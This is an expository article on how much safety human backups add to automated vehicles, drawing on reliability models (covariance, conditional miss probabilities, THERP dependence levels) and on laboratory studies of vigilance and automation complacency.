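# Human safety drivers and remote operators as backups for automated vehicles

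## What a backup is, and where humans serve as one

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which hardware and software do some or all of the driving. Most still have a person as a backup, such as the owner behind the wheel, an employee in a test car or an operator at a desk in another city. Defenders of the technology often cite this person as a safeguard for when the software fails. Reliability engineering, which estimates how often systems fail and how much spare components help, can be used to assess how much protection the person adds.

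If the automation fails once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is a driving situation that calls for a correct response, and the person watching it misses one failure in 100, multiplying the two rates gives one accident in 100,000 demands. This calculation is valid only if the one in 100 is the miss probability, which is the probability that the human fails to prevent harm given that the automation has already failed. A rate measured in ordinary driving can't be used in its place. If the watcher misses half of the situations that defeat the automation, the pair fails once in 2,000 demands, fifty times the calculated rate. The calculation can also overestimate the accident rate if the software fails in situations that people find trivial, such as a police officer waving traffic around a crash.

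### Channels and common causes

A system has redundancy when more than one component could prevent the same accident. Engineers call each of these components a channel. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang et al., 2018) describes a purely technical version for cars. A nominal channel drives the car. If it has a critical error, a simpler channel, the safety supervisor, takes over and brings the car to a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stopped state. A human backup takes the supervisor's place in this design, and must detect the error and act on it in time. An error that neither channel detects leaves the car in a hazardous state. The car may then crash, the error may be detected late or, with luck, nothing may happen.

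Redundancy appeals to engineers because each added component sharply reduces the chance that they all fail at once. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey give the textbook example in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016). If one component fails one time in 10, two will both fail one time in 100, and three will all fail one time in 1,000. This holds only if the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one component does not change the probability that another fails.

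A traveller with an early flight might set two alarm clocks. If both draw power from the same wall socket, one blown fuse stops them both, so the second clock adds much less protection than it would if the two failed independently. This is a common-cause failure, in which one shared condition makes several channels fail. A battery in the second clock removes that particular cause, but it does not help a traveller who has misread the departure time and set both clocks an hour late.

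Nuclear plants keep several emergency diesel generators in case outside power fails, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long had to judge how likely such backups are to fail together. NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) describes a generator that began to vibrate severely during a 24-hour test run because the flexible coupling between engine and generator had cracked. The other generators had similar cracks, and the utility had to take a second one out of service. The rubber in the couplings had hardened with age. The utility had seen such cracks 20 years earlier but had not recognized them as a sign of wear.

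In another NRC case, paint had jammed the fuel linkage of one generator, while its twin had no fresh paint on it. The NRC still saw a potential common cause, because the plant had skipped a post-maintenance check meant to protect both machines. A shared cause can also make two components fail in different ways. For example, a low sun can cause a car's software to misread a cyclist and dazzle the driver, who then doesn't see the cyclist either. To calculate the probability that both components fail, the NRC therefore adds a term for shared causes to the product of the independent probabilities. The agency concedes that its method can overstate or understate the risk in a given case.

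A person seems a good second channel because people and computers are so different. *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) reprints a well-known 1951 list by the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues, which credits humans with judgement and improvisation, and machines with speed and repetitive work. Channels that differ should fail on different occasions, but engineers have learned to be wary of that inference even for software. Törngren and colleagues note that US aviation guidance discourages relying mainly on several independently written versions of a program, because the gain is very hard to quantify. The inference is better founded for a human backup, since a human differs from a computer far more than a second program differs from the first, but the benefit still has to be measured.

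A person may also put in less effort on learning that someone or something else is doing the same job, whereas a spare generator runs no worse when there is another reliable one. Cymek and colleagues, writing about pairs of human operators, name this awareness as the reason the multiplication rule does not hold for people.

### What the SAE levels require of the human

The usual vocabulary for these arrangements comes from SAE International, an association of engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere and in all conditions). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for human backups.

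At Level 2 (partial automation), the system steers and controls speed. The driver must watch the road and the system at all times, respond to anything the system does not recognise, and take over immediately when necessary.

At Level 3 (conditional automation), an automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions, such as motorway traffic jams. The person may look away but must remain "receptive", which SAE International illustrates with a fire alarm that people can hear without having been watching it. When the system detects a fault in itself or is about to leave its permitted conditions, it issues a takeover request, and the person must then drive or stop the car.

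Level 4 (high automation) requires nothing of anyone on board while the system is engaged. The system reaches a minimal risk condition by itself, so a person in the driver's seat is a passenger and may sleep. Some Level 4 systems drive only part of a trip, such as the motorway stretch, and a person drives the rest. In driverless operation, nobody on board drives or stands ready to take over, as in a robotaxi. SAE International allows for Level 4 designs that prevent passengers from taking over, because human intervention can itself increase the risk of a crash.

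An SAE level records the manufacturer's design intention. SAE International states that no set of tests can conclusively establish a level, and that a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep still holds the role of fallback. The levels therefore identify who is supposed to act as the backup, but not how well that person performs. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) considers this a serious defect and argues that Level 2 is "leftover allocation", in which designers automate whatever they can and assume that the human will do the rest. It compares the driver to a member of a two-person team who has never seen the instructions, must finish the assignment without notice if the partner stops, and will take all the blame. SAE International's answer, in effect, is that its document describes roles and imposes no requirements. That answer is partly fair, and it shifts the criticism to the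 manufacturers and regulators who treat the levels as a guide to design.

### Four roles for a human backup

The driver of a Level 2 car has the same view of the road as any other driver, with hands and feet close to the controls. Often the only warning is seeing the car do something wrong. In one of SAE International's examples, a driver brakes after noticing that the cruise control is not keeping its distance from the car ahead in a curve. Reminders to keep both hands on the wheel concern the driver's behaviour and do not warn of hazards. Merat and Louw give missing or obstructed lane markings as a possible cause of silent failure, an automation error that comes without a warning. How long the driver has to act depends on the hazard. At 100 kilometres per hour a car covers about 28 metres every second, so a driver who needs two seconds to understand and respond travels about 56 metres in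 that time.

The occupant of a Level 3 car may be reading instead of watching the road. A takeover request can prompt them to drive, as can a mechanical failure that anyone would feel, such as a burst tyre. SAE International specifies only that the system continues to drive for "at least several seconds" after a request. If the occupant does not respond, the vehicle may be able to stop in its lane with the hazard lamps on. The Level 3 design has the system monitor its own performance and includes no second monitor, so the system sends no request when it fails to detect an error. The occupant is therefore a backup for failures that the system detects or a person can feel, and for very little else.

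Safety drivers work in test vehicles, where they must notice and correct the automation's errors. SAE International classifies a car designed for Level 4 as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it, but the test driver's work resembles that of a Level 2 driver. Both have a full view through the windscreen, no dependable warning, and only as much time to react as the hazard allows. Unlike most owners, safety drivers are trained to supervise the automation and do it as a job. But the software they supervise is designed to drive without human help, so long stretches may pass with nothing to correct. Deciding when to intervene is also hard, because braking at the first doubt hides what the software would have done, while waiting to find out leaves less time to avoid a crash. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

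Remote operators do one of two jobs, remote assistance or remote driving. In remote assistance, a distant person responds to queries from the vehicle or suggests a path, while the vehicle keeps control. In SAE International's example, a driverless car stops for an object in its lane. The assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. The vehicle's query alerts the assistant, because nobody watches each car continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 robotaxis. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) cites the company's statements that these agents do not steer or drive, and that only a separate team in the United States could move a stopped vehicle.

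A remote assistant has no fixed deadline because the car can wait, though Törngren and colleagues point out that stopping in a tunnel or the fast lane of a motorway is itself risky. An assistant therefore cannot stop a car that is about to hit someone, and the British standards body's definition of remote assistance excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention (BSI, 2023). Bad advice can still do harm, for instance if the assistant mistakes a concrete block for a bag. Seven companies told the US senator Edward Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) replied that a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo vehicle casts doubt on this.

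In remote driving, a distant person steers, brakes and accelerates over a data link. BSI also counts monitoring the surroundings in order to intervene at once as remote driving. Remote drivers see only what the link transmits. They may be alerted by something on the screen or, if they are the fallback for a Level 3 vehicle, by a takeover request. They have as much time to respond as a driver in the car would, minus the link's delay. The Verge reported that Waymo put the delay for its assistance service at about 150 milliseconds from American centres and 250 from abroad. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. Delays differ between companies, and none of the seven disclosed how often its assistants intervene, Markey said in Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Without that number, outsiders cannot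 work out how many demands remote staff face or how many they miss.

### Three ways of failing together

A machine's good record can make the human watching it less attentive. Psychologists distinguish vigilance decrement, the decline in detecting rare events as time spent watching grows, from automation complacency, which is insufficient checking of an automated system, typically because it has seldom failed. Unlike the decrement, complacency can be present in the first minute of a shift, after months of trouble-free driving. Cymek and colleagues link complacency to "learned carelessness", in which people who work with a highly reliable system learn to direct their attention elsewhere. Better automation may then improve safety less than it seems to. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers cut the failure rate from one in 1,000 demands to one in 10,000, and the watcher's miss probability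 rises from one in 100 to one in 10 as a result. The pair then fails exactly as often as before. Experiments are needed to measure how much the miss probability rises in practice.

The same situation can be hard for both the automation and its human backup. Direct sunlight degrades a camera image and dazzles a driver, and heavy snow hides lane markings from both software and people. SAE International acknowledges that a human driver could not manage some conditions either, such as white-out snowstorms and glare ice. Even an alert, well-trained watcher may miss these cases, so measures that improve attention will not make the two sets of failures independent. The size of the error in a calculation that assumes independence depends on what share of the automation's failures happen in such conditions.

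The automation and its human backup may also depend on the same sensors or data link. A driver in the car can see the road directly, but a remote operator who looks through the vehicle's cameras has the same blind spots as the automation, and any dirt on the lens affects both. The occupant of a Level 3 car relies on the automation for the alarm, because the system that has gone wrong is also the one that has to send the takeover request. A network outage cuts remote operators off from every car in the area, and it may happen during the same storm or power cut that has left many of those cars in need of help.

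## Reliability models of a human who watches a machine

To estimate how much a human backup adds, an analyst needs the probability that the human and the machine fail on the same demand. One derivation comes from breast screening, where a program marks features of an X-ray image that could indicate cancer. A radiologist then studies the image and the marks and decides whether to call the patient back for tests. The program and the radiologist are two channels for noticing a suspicious feature, since a cancer goes unnoticed only if both overlook it. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) derives how often such a pair fails when some images are harder than others.

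### Joint failures and covariance

Take a single demand x. Let m(x) be the probability that the machine fails on it, and h(x) the probability that the human does. Suppose that the two work separately, so that the human's chance of success depends on the demand itself and not on what the machine did. The probability that both fail on x is then m(x) × h(x). Since nobody knows which demand will come next, the analyst averages this product over all demands, weighting each by how often it occurs. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus a covariance:

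P(both fail) = M × H + cov(m, h)

M and H are the average failure probabilities of the machine and the human. The covariance is the average of (m(x) − M) × (h(x) − H). Demands that are harder than usual for both, or easier than usual for both, raise it, and demands that are harder than usual for one but easier than usual for the other lower it. If the covariance is zero, the probability that both fail is M × H.

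Two channels can be independent on every single demand and still fail together more often overall than the multiplication rule predicts. Software engineers met the same effect when they had separate teams write the same program, in the hope that the versions would fail on different inputs. *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) recounts a well-known experiment by Knight and Leveson in which pairs of versions failed together, on average, far more often than the rule predicts, though far less often than a single version failed. Eckhardt and Lee's explanation is that some inputs are harder than others for every team. If both versions come from the same kind of development process, m and h are the same function and their covariance becomes a variance, which is never negative, so on average the versions fail together at least as often as independence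 would predict.

Littlewood and Miller pointed out that the covariance can be negative if the versions come from different processes. This more hopeful case may apply to a human and a computer. The mathematics does not determine whether a human backup does better or worse than the multiplication rule predicts, because that depends on which demands the human and the computer each fail on.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 90% of demands are easy for both the machine and the human, and the other 10% are hard for both.

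| | Easy demands | Hard demands | Average over all demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of demands | 90% | 10% | |
| Machine fails | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0109 |
| Human fails | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.039 |
| Both fail | 0.00001 | 0.03 | 0.003 |

An analyst who knew only the averages would multiply 0.0109 by 0.039 and predict about 0.0004 joint failures per demand, or one in 2,350. The true figure is about 0.003, or one in 330, seven times the prediction. The difference of 0.0026 is the covariance.

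Dividing the joint failures by the machine's failures gives a miss probability of about 0.28, seven times the human's average failure rate of 0.039. The miss probability is higher because 92% of the machine's failures happen on hard demands, where the human fails three times in ten. The human performs exactly as well on each demand as someone driving alone, with no boredom or complacency.

The pair can also fail less often than the multiplication rule predicts. With both averages unchanged, people might fail on only one in 1,000 of the demands that are hard for the machine and on about 4.3% of the rest. The pair would then fail on about 0.00005 of demands, nearly nine times less often than the rule predicts. Two safety drivers with the same overall record could therefore differ greatly in value, depending on which demands the software in their cars fails on.

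### When the machine changes the human

Strigini and colleagues set out the covariance formula but decided that it did not suit their problem. The formula holds only if the radiologist examines the image as if the program were not there, and judges a feature the same way whether the radiologist or the program found it. A clinic can ask its radiologists to look at the image alone before turning to the marks, but it cannot be sure that they do. A radiologist who sees the marks from the start may, for example, skim unmarked areas. The program then changes h(x), which can no longer be estimated from records of how well radiologists perform without the program. The three researchers also doubted that anyone could separate noticing a feature from interpreting it, or estimate the covariance in practice.

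They therefore turned to a model that allows for any influence of the machine on the human. It conditions the human's failure on what the machine did, with the vertical bar standing for "given that":

P(human fails) = P(human fails | machine works) × P(machine works) + P(human fails | machine fails) × P(machine fails)

In screening, the radiologist makes the final decision, so a human failure is a failure of the whole system. The equation holds however the radiologist reacts to the program, because the two conditional probabilities already reflect that reaction. But someone has to measure both probabilities with the program in use.

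The same equation describes a supervised car if its terms are reinterpreted slightly. P(human fails | machine fails) is the miss probability. P(human fails | machine works) is the probability that a person causes harm by overriding a car that was driving correctly, for instance by braking hard in front of a close follower. Arguments about backups often omit this second probability, which sets a minimum accident rate because even perfect software would not prevent crashes that the backup causes.

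Let t be the difference between the two conditional probabilities, so that a large t means that the human does much worse when the machine has failed. The equation then becomes:

P(human fails) = P(human fails | machine works) + P(machine fails) × t

The benefit of a better machine is therefore proportional to t. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with made-up but realistic figures for a program that marks cancers for radiologists. The program overlooks 7% of cancers that are easy to detect and 41% of difficult ones. Radiologists miss 14% of the easy cancers when the program has marked them and 18% when it has not. They miss 40% of the difficult cancers when the program has marked them and 90% when it has not. If nine in ten cancers are easy, the radiologists miss 18.9% overall.

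If engineers cut the program's failures on easy cases by a factor of ten, the clinic still misses 18.7% of cancers, because the radiologists hardly needed help with those cases. The same improvement on difficult cases, which are nine times rarer, lowers the figure to 17.1%. By the same reasoning, a developer who wants to reduce crashes in supervised cars should work first on the failures that human drivers are likely to miss, even if other failures are more common.

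A large t has two possible explanations, and Strigini and colleagues warn against confusing them. The radiologist may rely on the program and err when it does, or the cases may vary in difficulty, with both the program and the radiologist succeeding on the easier ones and failing on the harder ones without either affecting the other. Telling these explanations apart requires sorting the cases more finely, and there may be too few cases to do that. The same ambiguity arises in supervised driving. If safety drivers miss a quarter of the software's failures, they may be inattentive, or the missed failures may be ones that an alert driver would also miss.

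The miss probability therefore depends on the machine as well as the driver, and each software release can change it even if the driver stays the same. In the invented example, if engineers cut the machine's failures on easy demands by a factor of ten, the miss probability rises from 0.28 to 0.30 because a larger share of the remaining failures occurs on hard demands. If they make the same improvement on hard demands instead, the miss probability falls to 0.16, and joint failures fall almost tenfold.

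Trial results are also hard to apply to everyday use because trials include far more cancers than a clinic would see. Fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer, so a trial with the usual proportion would take too long. An analyst can correct for a different mix of easy and difficult cases by changing the weights in the average, but no such correction exists for how seeing cancers so often affects radiologists. Driving simulators have the same problem, since a participant may face a failure every few minutes.

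### When better automation raises the risk

Strigini and colleagues mention in passing that people might become less attentive as the machine gets better. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, build their analysis around this possibility. They consider test cars with a safety driver and start from a simple product:

unprevented failures per mile = automation failures per mile × miss probability

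They then argue that the miss probability depends on how often the automation fails, and that the relationship is far from linear. They divide it into five regions, which a test programme would enter in turn as its software improved.

A car that fails often and dangerously, for example by trying to leave the road every few seconds, does not belong on public roads, and the driver should end the test. When failures are moderately frequent, the driver stays alert because the next one is probably only minutes away. The main risks are then that the driver corrects a failure badly or eventually gets tired.

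Koopman and Osyk consider infrequent failures the most dangerous, because the software fails too often to be safe without help but too rarely to hold the driver's attention. They call this range of failure rates the "valley of degraded supervision". If failures are very infrequent and the system detects most of them itself, even a fairly disengaged driver may be good enough. This resembles Level 3 as manufacturers intend it. If the automation is believed to essentially never fail, the driver is there only in case that belief is wrong, and it is hard to know how to assess the driver's effectiveness.

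In this account, the driver gets steadily worse from the first region to the last, but the risk is highest in the valley, before the last region. Koopman and Osyk draw two curves, which they call hypothetical, one for drivers who remain fairly effective and a lower one for drivers who do not. On part of the lower curve, the supervised test car is less safe than an ordinary car with a human driver. They advise companies to supervise safety drivers more strictly as the software moves from moderately frequent to infrequent failures, though a manager might be tempted to relax supervision because the cars seem to need less watching.

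The figures in this table are invented, but they produce a valley of the same kind.

| Miles per automation failure | Failures that the driver misses | Miles per unprevented failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 60% | about 17,000 |
| 100,000 | 90% | about 111,000 |

The software in the second row fails one-tenth as often as the software in the first, yet the car has twice as many unprevented failures. Suppose an improvement in the software divides its failure rate by a and multiplies the probability that the human misses a failure by b. The rate of unprevented failures is then multiplied by b/a, so it rises only if b is greater than a. Between the first two rows, a is 10 and b is 20, so the rate doubles. Between the second and third rows, a is again 10 but b is only 3, so the rate falls.

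The miss probability cannot exceed 100%, which limits how large b can get. A driver who initially misses 1% of failures can become at most 100 times worse. Cutting the software's failure rate by a factor of more than 100 therefore lowers the risk, even if the driver falls asleep. Software that fails less than once in 10,000 miles is safer with nobody watching than the supervised car in the first row.

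Enough improvement in the software will therefore always bring the system out of the valley, but the improvement needed may be large. A company with excellent safety drivers has the most safety to lose when their attention slips. If the driver originally missed only one failure in 1,000, the software might have to become 1,000 times better before the developer could be sure of a net gain.

The valley may not be as deep as the lower curve suggests. Strigini and colleagues observe that the screening program misses cancers so rarely in normal use that radiologists might not notice an improvement, and therefore might not change their habits. The same argument applies to cars once failures are rare enough. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year cannot tell from experience whether the car fails every 100,000 miles or every million, so this improvement should do little to make the driver more careless.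 Attention could still fall for other reasons, such as boredom or an employer's assurances that the software is excellent.

The product also treats all failures as equally serious. A release that removed many harmless failures, such as hesitant starts at junctions, would make failures rarer without removing much danger. If the driver relaxed as a result, risk could rise by more than the formula indicates. If the release removed the most dangerous failures first, risk could rise by less, or not at all.

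Laboratory experiments on monitoring provide some evidence of how steeply the probability of a miss rises as failures become rarer. On the road, this probability can also rise because developers have fixed the easy failures, as the calculation with easy and hard demands showed, so a rise would not prove that drivers had become inattentive.

### Dependence in human reliability analysis

Nuclear engineers had to deal with dependent human errors long before automated cars had safety drivers. They use human reliability analysis to estimate the probability that operators will make a mistake, and include that estimate in the risk assessment for the whole plant. The best-known early method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out for the NRC in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980).

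THERP treats two tasks as dependent if success or failure on one changes the probability of failure on the other. Whaley and Kelly (2012) note in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* that this definition covers tasks performed by the same person or by different people. The analyst first estimates N, the probability of an error on the second task by itself, then rates the dependence between the tasks at one of five levels and uses the formula for that level to find the probability of a second failure given the first. The last two columns of this table apply the formulas to the average human failure rate in the invented example and to a much more reliable person.

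| Level of dependence | Probability of the second failure, given the first | If N = 0.039 | If N = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.039 | 0.001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If an analyst assumes even low dependence, the probability of the second failure given the first is at least 5%, however reliable the second person is. A backup who would fail once in 1,000 times if the failures were independent then reduces accidents by a factor of at most 20, not 1,000. At high dependence, the limit is a factor of two. The miss probability of 0.28 in the invented example lies between the values for moderate and high dependence.

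Applying these levels to a car means treating the automation's failure as the first event and the driver's failure to catch it as the second. THERP's definition does not quite cover this, because it concerns human tasks. In SPAR-H, a simpler descendant of THERP that Whaley and Kelly worked on, the first event may also be an equipment failure. The structure therefore extends reasonably to cars, but the numbers come from judgements about control rooms.

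The two methods also start from opposite assumptions about whether errors are dependent. THERP deals with small steps, such as pressing buttons and turning switches, and requires the analyst to justify any claim of independence. SPAR-H deals with whole human failures, each made up of many such steps, and Whaley and Kelly want a "compelling reason" before an analyst assumes dependence. They trace dependence to mindset, because an operator who has misunderstood the situation will keep making errors that fit the misunderstanding until new information corrects it. An alarm, a change of shift or even a trip to the toilet can be enough to correct it. If the first error was a slip and the operator still understands what is happening, a second error is no more likely than before.

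Whaley and Kelly's list of reasons to suspect dependence includes a lack of feedback and a situation that looks like one the operator has often experienced. Both could apply to a safety driver. Suppose the car has braked for pedestrians 1,000 times but has not detected the next one. Nothing in the car indicates the error, and for the first second or two the approach looks like all the others. The driver expects the car to brake and may interpret its steady speed as slightly late braking. A takeover request would break this mindset. By these criteria, an analyst should assume at least some dependence for silent failures and could assume less for failures that the system signals.

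Herberger and Boring, human reliability specialists at Idaho National Laboratory, object that THERP's fixed levels of dependence do not cover the possible range consistently. The table has one large gap, between 0.18 and 0.52. The formulas also never give a result below N, so they cannot describe a human who is especially good at catching the machine's errors, even though a negative covariance is quite possible. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) criticises THERP and other methods of its generation more broadly, for relying heavily on expert judgement and largely neglecting the mental processes behind errors. In 2021 the NRC published a newer model, in which the analyst works out how a first failure changes the circumstances of later actions.

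Control-room numbers would transfer badly to driving. In *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) explain that the method's basic error rate for an action, 0.001, reflects simple acts such as pressing a button or turning a dial. The analyst adjusts the rate for stress, training, available time and other influences. An operator has "extra time" to diagnose a problem only when more than 30 minutes are available. A safety driver may have two seconds to notice a problem, understand it and steer. Analysts of automated driving can still borrow the nuclear industry's habit of asking what links two failures, and its reluctance to treat any backup as almost perfectly independent.

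### Recent models of drivers and remote operators

A group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) has done much of the work of adapting these methods to automated vehicles. In *Exploring Performance-Shaping Factors for Human-Autonomy Teams in Automated Driving System Operations*, Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2024) treat a Level 3 car and its driver as a team, list the factors that influence each, and look for counterparts between the two lists. For example, the driver's attention corresponds to how the car divides its computing power among tasks, and the driver's experience to how thoroughly the developer has tested the software.

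Influences such as weather, road geometry and dense traffic act on both members of the team. They create covariance because the same rain can raise both m(x) and h(x). Correa-Jullian and colleagues do not calculate the size of this covariance, give error probabilities or apply a THERP level, and they write that researchers still have to collect the data for such estimates. Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Autonomy Teams*, extend the approach, again qualitatively, to remote operators of Level 4 fleets, adding influences such as network delay and the number of vehicles per operator.

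The same group ran a simulator experiment with 72 people, according to UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems*. The researchers set out to build a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each has a table of probabilities that depends on the variables influencing it. Such a network can represent the conditional model of Strigini and colleagues, with a separate miss probability for each combination of traffic and warning. The probability of a collision was 6% for drivers who received a timely warning and up to 52% for those who received none.

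*The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which each person drove four runs of about five minutes, two in light traffic and two in heavy. The simulated car followed another at about 60 kilometres per hour. Between two and four minutes into each run, the software began to follow too closely, so that the gap became dangerous when the car in front slowed. In half of the runs, a message to brake appeared once the time to collision fell below five seconds. In the others, the driver had to notice the problem unaided.

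The two collision rates show why a system's ability to detect its own failures matters. If a car warns its driver of 90% of its failures and the simulator rates apply, using the worst figure for silent failures, the overall miss probability is 0.9 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.52, or about 0.11. Nearly half of the collisions then come from the 10% of failures that occur without a warning. If the car detected 99% of its failures, the miss probability would be about 0.065, and better detection could reduce it very little further. To prevent many more collisions, a developer would have to help drivers respond better to warnings or make the automation fail less often.

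These rates do not apply directly to safety drivers. The participants retained in the 2026 analysis were volunteers aged 19 to 39. They met a failure in every run, which probably kept them more alert than months of smooth driving would. But they had only a brief introduction to the simulator, whereas a professional would have trained for the job.

The experiment does support one part of Koopman and Osyk's argument, that people adjust to the failures they experience. Before the session, 74% of participants agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle, and afterwards only 28% did. But a driver who trusts a car less does not necessarily detect more of its errors. The researchers also did not vary how often the automation failed, which they would have to do to trace the curve. In 2026, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues were still planning to combine the trust ratings with reaction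 times and crash rates, and to use them to build and validate the complete network.

Correa-Jullian's dissertation, *Human-Autonomy Teams in Automated Driving Systems* (2025), applies the approach in three case studies, which cover drivers who use basic assistance features, the transfer of control in conditional automation, and remote operators who supervise a fleet. None covers a trained safety driver in a test car, which is the role Koopman and Osyk had in mind. The simulator runs that had no warning come closest to that driver's situation.

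### The missing measurements

Nobody has published the main quantities that these formulas require for a real fleet with safety drivers. The miss probability for each class of demand is unpublished, so the covariance is also unknown, and even its sign is uncertain. Nobody has measured how the miss probability changes as the same software improves from one failure in 100 miles to one in 100,000, which would be needed to turn Koopman and Osyk's sketch into a measured curve. Nor does anyone know how much harm safety drivers cause by overriding a car that was driving correctly.

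The state of a human who watches a machine is hard to observe. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, review models of pilots and cockpit automation. They find that researchers understand vigilance, boredom and trust in a general way but struggle to define them precisely or measure them directly. They add that safety analysts have traditionally counted humans only as a means of reducing hazards and have left out how they fail.

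The larger obstacle is the number of failures a measurement would require. To show with 95% confidence that safety drivers miss no more than 1% of failures, a company would have to record about 300 failures in a row without a miss. If the software fails once in 10,000 miles, that takes 3 million miles. If only one failure in ten involves a hard demand, the same test for hard demands alone takes 30 million miles. The company will probably release new software many times in that period, and each release can change the miss probability.

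Even the count of failures is uncertain, because after each early intervention the company has to reconstruct the scene in a simulation and estimate what the software would have done. In a laboratory, researchers can trigger as many failures as they need and know exactly when each one begins. But triggering that many makes failures common, so the experiments don't directly measure how people behave when failures are rare.

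## Laboratory studies of watching for rare failures

In the 1940s, psychologists began to measure how well people watch for rare events, after radar operators had missed signals late in their shifts. The best-known experiment of the period is Norman Mackworth's clock test of 1948. Participants watched a pointer move round a blank dial in one-second steps for two hours, and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They detected noticeably fewer jumps after the first half-hour. The display behaved the same way throughout, so the drop was a vigilance decrement, a decline in detection as time spent watching increases.

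The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge applied such findings to automation in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). As Strauch (2017) summarises her argument, designers automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, then ask the person to check that the machine is doing it properly. People watch poorly after about 30 minutes, so the operator needs an alarm, and somebody then has to make sure that the alarm works. Automation also takes away practice, so that "a formerly experienced operator may now be an inexperienced one". Bainbridge's paper contained no experiment, but Strauch cites earlier work by Wickens and Kessel, who found that people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored automation.

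### Complacency in a simulated cockpit

The classic experiments on automation complacency followed ten years later. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the main procedure. Twenty-four adults aged 19 to 43 sat at a computer that simulated three cockpit tasks. They kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks, while software monitored four gauges and corrected any malfunction. There were 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. When the software missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key. Each person completed four half-hour sessions.

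The software's reliability stayed constant for one group. It caught 87.5% of malfunctions for half of these people, leaving them two to find every ten minutes, and 56.25% for the other half, leaving them seven. For the other group, the variable group, reliability switched between the same two levels every ten minutes. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but the variable group did significantly better after that. Its detection rate passed 80% after the first 40 minutes, while the constant group's stayed low. The researchers shut the software off for the last 20 minutes, so participants had to find all 16 malfunctions themselves. The constant group improved but still detected fewer than the variable group.

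This is weaker evidence than it may seem for the claim that more reliable automation makes people less attentive. Within the constant group, people whose software missed two malfunctions every ten minutes did no worse than people whose software missed seven. Performance depended on whether the reliability changed. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people who keep seeing the same behaviour form an early opinion of the machine and stop revising it. That could happen to a safety driver whose software behaves the same way for months. But the experiment doesn't show how steeply Koopman and Osyk's miss probability rises as failures become rarer, because a 3.5-fold difference in failure rate had no measurable effect, and even the better software failed every five minutes on average.

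The 1993 paper also reports that when the gauges were the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the software was. In the main experiment, the researchers had told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel while also supervising the gauges. Complacency therefore appeared only when people had other work to do. A safety driver who has nothing to do but watch the road should be less prone to it, unless the driver is also using a phone or a data-entry screen.

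### Watching a simulated car drive

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, looked for Mackworth's effect in simulated automated driving. Twenty-two young adults monitored a simulated self-driving car for 40 minutes and pressed a button on the steering wheel when they saw a vehicle stopped dangerously at an intersection, a hazard the automation could not detect. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a press release on the study. They also reacted more slowly as the drive went on, and described the monitoring as difficult and stressful.

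The same researchers then tested whether drivers detect fewer dangers when monitoring is more demanding. Rice University's *Warning: automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) reports this follow-up, which used 60 licensed drivers with an average age of about 20. The simulated car travelled at 60 miles per hour through fog, and each stopped vehicle was visible for a third of a second. About one stopped vehicle in 19 was dangerous because its front end jutted 38 centimetres into the lane. Half of the drivers passed a stopped vehicle every two seconds and half every four seconds. The vehicles alternated between left and right for some drivers and appeared on a random side for others.

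Drivers detected more hazards at the slower pace and when they knew which side to watch. Overall, detection fell after the first ten minutes and then levelled off. From the first ten minutes to the last, it dropped by 20% in the most demanding condition and by 6% in the least demanding, but the study was too small to rule out chance as the cause of this difference.

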